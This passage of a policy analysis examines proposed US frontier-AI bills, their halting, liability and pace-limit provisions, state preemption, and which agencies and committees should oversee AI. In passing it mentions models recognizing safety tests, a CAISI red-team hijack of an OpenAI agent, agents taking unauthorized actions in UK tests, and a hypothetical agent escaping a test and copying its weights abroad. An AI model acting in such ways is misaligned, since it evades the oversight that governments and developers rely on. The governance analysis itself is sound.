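Any of these powers could be abused. A president could have a model blocked because its developer had criticized him, or let a dangerous one through because its developer had donated to his campaign. The July FRONTIER text guards against the first abuse better than the second. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order, which would need a full written finding, would expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

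A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but no one could force the Secretary to act. Congress would receive copies of any orders the Secretary issued. It would also be useful for Congress to receive the referrals that didn't lead to an order.

The July text also makes these orders the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under it, Commerce could not have suspended Fable 5 by private letter on those grounds, though it might have tried to cite others.

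Anthropic circulated a draft bill that sets a much higher barrier to halting a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this requirement because two of its models were suspended without a public explanation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Requiring a judge's approval gives developers good protection against a vindictive official, but it is slow if an agent is already attacking a power grid. Letting officials suspend a model for a few days, and requiring a judge's approval to extend the suspension, would address both concerns.

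### Who pays for the harm

Blocking powers depend on officials recognizing a danger in time. Under liability, a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it even if officials miss the danger.

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would settle much of the argument in cases like the class action against OpenAI, because victims would not need to show that anyone at the company had meant to attack them.

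The July FRONTIER text has no section on developers' liability to victims. It leaves generally applicable laws in place, so courts would decide victims' claims under rules written for other products. OpenAI's blueprint favours liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint states this only as a principle, and thinks whether the rest of the blueprint has any force will depend on turning that principle into a workable standard.

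Even under a clear liability standard, a developer worth $500 billion whose model causes $2 trillion in damage can pay for at most a quarter of it. Developers therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, even if they are careful about moderate ones. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. Liability complements testing well for break-ins like those of 2026, but it is a poor substitute for testing where the possible harm is an epidemic.

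### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE is the first bill to let the government regulate how quickly AI improves, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a frontier model, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

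Limits on inputs are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities because officials can check how many chips a company uses. But a company that finds a better training method could improve its models rapidly without using more chips. Limits on capabilities address the actual concern but depend on tests that models may be able to recognize.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his outline for legislation, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If each generation took 120 days to develop and depended on help from the one before, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, and a company would produce about 1.7 generations a year instead of three. The effect would be smaller if staff could make good progress with the older model during the wait.

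The usual objection to a limit is that China would catch up. Amodei himself says that stopping development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. A bill could require officials to relax the limit if a foreign developer came within a stated distance of American developers. The limit would then depend on intelligence about foreign models, and that intelligence may be poor.

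Some legislators want less than SAFE, and others want much more. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would only have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. This would burden developers little and would provide evidence for setting a limit later. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department.

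### What happens to state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was the most disputed part of the July FRONTIER Act. The bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what preemption was aimed at. States could still have protected children and regulated how businesses use AI.

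The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, gave an example from online safety, where some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers was most worried about the cost to smaller businesses.

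That argument is weaker for frontier AI, because most duties in the state laws apply only to very large companies and the three laws share most of their wording. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued on the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Illinois did this when it added a compulsory audit to the California model.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described the draft from which FRONTIER came as the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so much state law.

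Trahan's November revision would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, and neither SAFE nor MONITOR would override stronger state laws. A federal minimum of this kind lets states fill gaps that Congress has missed. However, companies may lose the single standard they were offered in return for accepting regulation, and some Republicans may withdraw their support as a result. If Congress has to accept some preemption to win those votes, it could at least delay each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty is in force. Otherwise, the state duties might disappear a year or more before anything replaced them.

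### Cost and lost innovation

Audits would probably be a modest cost for these companies. A developer that only just qualifies as large under FRONTIER spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI development, so a $5 million audit would add 1.5%. A developer at the bottom of the top tier spends ten times as much, so $50 million a year in assessments would also add 1.5%. These audit prices are guesses, since no market for such assessments exists yet.

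Delay is likely to cost more. If a two-week hold costs $50 million, as assumed earlier, the full 60 days under Gottheimer's bill would cost a developer about $214 million per model. The public would also go without the model's benefits during that time. An agency could reduce these losses by approving limited use during the review and by publishing how long each review took.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the July bill, argued that tying coverage to development spending spares smaller companies from paperwork. It should do so, at least until those companies grow. A start-up approaching $1 billion in spending might delay expanding or sell itself to a larger competitor, which would leave fewer companies developing frontier AI. Phasing in the duties over a year or two after a company crosses the threshold would weaken that incentive.

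### Eighteen months

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem.

METR measures progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. If that length doubles about every four months, there are 4.5 doublings in 18 months, and

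2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

so the length grows about 23-fold before most of SAFE applies. A model that could do four-hour tasks when the president signed the bill would have successors that could do tasks of about 90 hours, more than two working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, growth over the same period would be about sixfold.

This doesn't mean that AI would be 23 times as dangerous. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work that has to be correct. The measure doesn't show whether a model can help make a pathogen or whether it would attack anyone. The trend could also slow. But standards written for the models that exist when a bill is signed could easily be obsolete by the time developers first have to meet them.

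The July FRONTIER text might be no faster. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one, and the verifier could take six months to produce its first report. The first report could therefore take about two years even if Commerce issued the first licence on the day it finished the rules, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence.

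The delay could also leave enforcement of SAFE to a new administration. If a president signed the bill on 1 June 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 December 2028, about seven weeks before the next inauguration. A new administration could decline to enforce it, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Agencies need time to write rules carefully, because courts can strike down careless ones. Congress could still have the simpler duties take effect within 30 to 90 days. Developers already publish frameworks and report incidents under California law, so they could send the same documents to Commerce almost immediately. They could also preserve logs after an incident without a new regulator. The regulator could then use the 18 months to develop tests and standards, with a duty to update them just before they took effect.

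### After the November elections

Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The next Congress should be friendlier to them. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

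If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thinks this is probably possible, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action on AI. Overriding a veto would be much harder, requiring 11 Republican senators and, with 259 Democrats in the House, 31 Republican representatives. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry. Licensing or a limit on the pace of development would openly hold it back.

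The president might find it harder to veto a bill that most of the developers supported. The White House accord already states that its steps might become law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed legislation. The companies would want concessions in return for their support, probably on preemption or on the conditions for halting a model.

Supporters could also attach provisions to must-pass bills, such as those that fund the government or authorize the armed forces. A president who vetoed one of these bills to block an AI policy would put the rest of the bill at risk. Trump still vetoed the annual defence act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Congressional leaders can also remove a provision in the final negotiations. A provision in a yearly spending bill may lapse with the bill, so the defence act is a better place for permanent duties.

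Wiblin expects the widest agreement on stopping the theft of model weights and tightening chip exports. He thinks large majorities could support whistleblower protection, incident reporting to Congress and the kind of shutdown capability the AI Kill Switch Act would require. Securing weights would fill one of the largest gaps left by the responses of 2025 and 2026. Licensing, federal safety standards and limits on the pace of development do not yet have comparable support. Sponsors could write each of these as a section that would work if Congress passed it alone, and have the text ready to add to whichever bill is advancing when there are enough votes.

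## Which institutions should hold the work

The three main bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. It could block a dangerous model, but it would not know which foreign spies were trying to steal that model, and it could not help a hospital whose computers an agent had disabled. A comprehensive framework involves at least six jobs:

- testing models and their safeguards
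- collecting intelligence about people who want to steal or misuse them
- helping developers protect model weights
- writing rules and enforcing them
- responding to emergencies
- checking whether the framework still works

These jobs suit different organizations. Testers need the trust of the engineers at AI developers, while an enforcement office has to be willing to fine those developers. Whoever reviews the framework should have no other role in it, because people seldom judge their own work harshly.

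### The candidates

The table compares the bodies that already do some of this work.

| Body | Authority over developers | Staff and budget | Access to models | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None | Fewer than 200 staff; $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Commerce Department, with growing White House influence |
| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Little | Large, but mostly classified | Voluntary, under the June 2026 order | The president |
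| SI Force | None beyond its members' own powers | A committee of senior officials | Through its members' agencies | The president and his chief of staff |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Little; it can give orders to civilian federal agencies | About $3 billion in 2025, when it lost about a third of its staff | None of its own | Department of Homeland Security |
| UK AISI | None | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Voluntary, and the US government can interrupt it | British ministers |
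| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and have them withdrawn from the EU market | About 125 staff in 2025 | Compulsory for models on the EU market | European Commission |

CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is at most a tenth of the computing cost of developing one model large enough to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Next Web's staff figure doesn't show how many employees test models. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* gives the British budget and adds that ministers allocated £240 million in 2025, presumably for several years.

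Small bodies can still do good work. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

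The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that can compel a developer to cooperate with a test. But its powers depend on the European market, so a developer can postpone its scrutiny by releasing a model in Europe later than elsewhere.

No body in the table could do all six jobs. CISA already warns power companies and hospitals about attacks, which makes it a natural choice for emergencies, but it does not specialize in testing models. CAISI specializes in testing models but does not have CISA's role in warning companies and hospitals.

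### A design built around an intelligence hub

Rosen and Covino assign most of the jobs to agencies that already exist. Their information hub would be the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. CAISI would supply what it learns from developers and outside testers. The hub would combine this with classified intelligence and send warnings to CISA, other agencies and industry.

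The NSA would offer to help developers and data centres detect intruders. Congress would give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year, roughly matching UK AISI's funding. CAISI would also extend its testing to loss of control, automated AI research and the effectiveness of safeguards.

For emergencies, Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts who have already passed security checks. A Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) would meet when an incident crossed a defined severity level, and could quickly call in these experts to assess the danger and the response plans.

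Suppose an agent escapes from a test and copies its own weights to rented servers abroad. The developer tells CAISI. The hub knows from intercepted messages that a foreign spy service has noticed the servers, so it warns CISA, which alerts the organizations most at risk. The council calls in people who understand both the model and the foreign network, and they can start that day because they already have clearances.

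The scenario also reveals some weaknesses. CAISI's agreements with developers would still be voluntary, so the developer might not call. REACT could assess a plan to shut down every other copy of the model, but Rosen and Covino give it no power to make the developer shut them down. They also leave the severity thresholds for others to define. A threshold based on the amount of damage would convene the council too late in this case, whereas one based on "weights outside the developer's control" would convene it immediately.

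The design has an important practical advantage, which is that a president could set up much of it without waiting for Congress.

### RAND's four models

RAND researchers started from the question of what makes companies follow security rules. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied US security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the power grid, medical records, payment cards and government data. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity. They set out four models for AI, with these ratings:

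| Model | Who leads | Why a developer would comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Penalties, up to suspension of its operations | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | The General Services Administration, which runs a similar scheme for cloud services | It wants to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
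| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Its reputation | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Market pressure and useful assistance | Low | Low |

Rosen and Covino's design is closest to the last model, although they would give the government far better information and more staff. They also cover more risks than Mitch and colleagues, who concentrate on keeping AI systems secure. Rosen and Covino leave out the powers of the first model's institute, which could inspect developers, try to break into their systems and punish those that failed to fix a weakness.

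The two designs could work together. Intelligence agencies would tell the Commerce institute how foreign spies operate, and the institute would turn this into requirements for protecting model weights. Until Congress created such an institute, the government could make good security a condition of its purchases. This condition would have little effect on a developer that sold almost everything to private customers.

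The ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues say there was too little public data on regulated companies' security to show which regimes work best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI developers.

### One lead agency or several

A single lead agency makes it clear who is responsible. In late 2026, a developer whose agent had broken into a company's computers might have had to deal with the SI Force, California's emergency office, the FTC and several state attorneys general. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a task force that the Justice Department announced on 5 November, partly to keep its own offices from interfering with each other's AI cases. The task force is also the department's main contact with the SI Force, which is itself a coordinating group.

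But an agency that does everything may neglect its less prominent jobs, as happened when Congress put FEMA into a department focused on terrorism. It may also have conflicting aims. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of criticism that it put promotion first. CAISI could develop the same conflict, since its new official name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

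Dividing the work among several agencies also provides some protection. If a president dismissed the head of one agency, or a company gained too much influence over it, the others could continue their work.

A reasonable compromise is to have one agency receive every incident report and send it to the others, while a statute names the agency responsible for each job. The statute should also name a backup for each, in case the responsible agency has no director or has a conflict of interest. The receiving agency needs enough staff to notice when another agency has not acted on a report, but it does not need to control the others.

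### Intelligence or civilian leadership

President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the SI Force when he announced it on 4 October 2026. Clayton had become director two months earlier. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* also lists the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office as leaders. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

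The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the task force will also examine how AI companies report incidents and how agencies could respond better under existing powers. Its work extends well beyond spying. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes Clayton as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

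Intelligence agencies are well qualified for part of this work. They know which states are trying to steal model weights and how far foreign developers have progressed. Their staff have clearances and secure buildings, and Clayton has direct access to the president. A civilian agency might learn about a theft only after spies had carried it out.

Intelligence agencies know much less about an AI agent that misbehaves without any foreign involvement, because the evidence is in the developer's logs. They also have limited authority at home. American law, for example, denies the CIA police and subpoena powers. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates agencies and cannot fine a company. In 2025 a previous director announced that she would cut the office's staff by more than 40%, so the office is a less obvious place for a large new hub.

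Intelligence agencies can also have a reason to keep a flaw secret. The NSA knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. After unknown people obtained the NSA's tool and published it in 2017, other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw by then, but many computer owners had not installed Microsoft's patch. If a new AI model found hundreds of such flaws, the same agency would have to choose between getting them fixed and using them.

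Another objection is that secrecy protects bad decisions from criticism. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating models as a security matter can remove decisions about them from normal political debate, disclosure and oversight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the SI Force's leadership could overshadow privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

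A civilian regulator can publish its tests, consult the public on a draft rule and defend the rule in court. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that would fine companies for administrative failures and refer wilful crimes to the Justice Department.

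Civilian leadership does not guarantee openness, though. The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It also promotes American exports, so its leaders may hesitate to restrict a valuable product.

Intelligence agencies and civilian regulators are both needed, but the final decision about an American company's model fits better with a civilian regulator that has to give reasons and answer to a court. Intelligence officials could give the regulator classified evidence and ask it to act urgently. They could also lead on theft by foreign states, where their knowledge matters most.

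### How institutions fail

CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, which may be a sign that the institution is in trouble. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The Trump administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since run both.

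No statute requires CAISI to publish or protects its director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both are possible, but without a duty to publish, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had altered the findings.

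A statute would help, but it would not be enough without staff. The health department office that enforces the privacy of medical records has clear legal powers, but Mitch and colleagues report that its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 investigators at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose. An agency's backlog is therefore a useful warning sign, as is the number of models that developers release before the agency has finished testing them.

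An institution that has powers but lacks good tools can create false confidence. In the payment card industry, companies must scan their systems for weaknesses, but independent researchers found that some approved scanners missed known flaws. Companies with serious weaknesses therefore received certificates.

UK AISI is well funded and well staffed by comparison, but it has depended on voluntary access since it opened in 2023. Within a year, a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Access then improved. The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

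Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute early access. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the British until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

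The US government had an understandable reason for going first, because each new organization with access to a model adds some risk if the model has a dangerous flaw. But a second tester can notice what the first one missed. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in late July UK AISI had recorded 19 unauthorized actions by agents in 122 test runs. Such results would be useful to American officials too.

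AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced on 12 October that testing had resumed, 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1 and 20 days after the later September launches. The extent of the interruption is unclear because the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access and did not name every model now being tested.

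When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He had earlier declined to rule out a law on testing. Such a law could stop a developer from selling an untested model in Britain, but the US government could still refuse to allow the test.

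Two academics at the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial arrangements. They would also put the possible loss of access on the national risk register, so that an official would have to plan for it. Britain could offer its test results in return for access. A future president might still break the agreement, but doing so would damage diplomatic relations.

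UK AISI also needs closer domestic scrutiny. In a letter of 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

### Who in Congress should oversee AI

Congress is also divided over who should be in charge of AI policy, which falls under committees for commerce, intelligence, homeland security, foreign affairs and the armed forces, among others. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that several members due to lead committees were campaigning against such a panel, which could take over some of their work. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic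 leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

Committee leaders have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but their argument has some merit. The armed services committee already understands military networks, while a new committee would have to learn about them. But when agencies answer to too many committees, none may see the whole problem. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged Congress to reduce the number.

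Congress once had a committee like the one Van Hollen wants. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled almost all nuclear legislation. Its members became experts but also strong supporters of the industry, and critics of nuclear power had no other committee in Congress to turn to. A joint AI committee could avoid some of these problems if its members served limited terms and other committees could still hold hearings.

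A select committee that can investigate but not write laws is easier to create than one that can do both, because it takes less authority from existing committees. In 2023, the House used this model for its committee on competition with China. A similar committee for AI could keep a full list of risks, check which ones no law or agency covers, and refer each gap to the committee responsible.

In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems fail. It will use its members' contacts to find out what happened and inform Congress. Because a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, it will have to rely on what people choose to tell it.

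### Keeping the framework current

Even a well-run agency will enforce outdated rules if nobody can change them. Legislators can require reviews on fixed dates, give rules an expiry date, or delegate the power to adjust thresholds.

How often a rule is reviewed should depend on how fast the technology changes. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a compute threshold left unchanged for four years will be 3⁴, or 81, times too high. Reviewing the division of work between agencies every four years may be enough, but the threshold needs review at least once a year.

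Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. This is a good provision because reviews of a law often overlook the body that enforces it, but it leaves the Commission to judge its own office. The United States could assign a similar review to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and has often criticized federal agencies.

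An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. When a major surveillance power was about to expire in 2024, Congress renewed it for only two years and added limits on FBI searches. Congress would probably have made fewer changes without the deadline.

An expiry date can also end a useful programme by accident. High-risk chemical plants in the United States used to follow federal security standards, but Congress let the law behind the standards expire in July 2023, and CISA has been unable to enforce them since. The expiry date had not ensured that anyone kept the rules current either. Government auditors had found that officials had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

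Similarly, a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025. Congress took six weeks to revive it, at first only temporarily. A lapse like that during an AI incident could lead lawyers to advise a developer to say nothing.

Expiry dates are better suited to restrictions than to whole agencies. Congress could make testing, incident reporting and the regulator permanent, and let a limit on the pace of development expire after three years unless legislators renewed it. To prevent a deadlock in Congress from ending the limit at a dangerous moment, the regulator could extend the limit once, for perhaps six months, if it published evidence that the risk remained.

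Delegation lets an agency update a threshold without a new statute. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's computing threshold, but Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. American legislators could set a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and let the regulator choose a number within it after public consultation. They should grant this power explicitly, because courts have become less willing to accept an agency's interpretation of a vague law. Congress could overturn a bad choice by passing a resolution, though the president could veto the resolution.

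The regulator should be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it. The July FRONTIER Act would let it only raise the threshold. A regulator that could also lower it might cover too many companies. Legislators could guard against this by requiring test results that show dangerous ability in models below the current threshold before the regulator lowers it.

Someone must also be required to act on the reviews. The scientific reviews under the ozone treaty matter because governments can tighten the treaty's limits afterwards. For AI, a statute could give the regulator 90 days after each review to adopt the recommendations or publish reasons for refusing. It could also require an extra review after any serious incident, including an assessment of which risks the incident had drawn attention away from.
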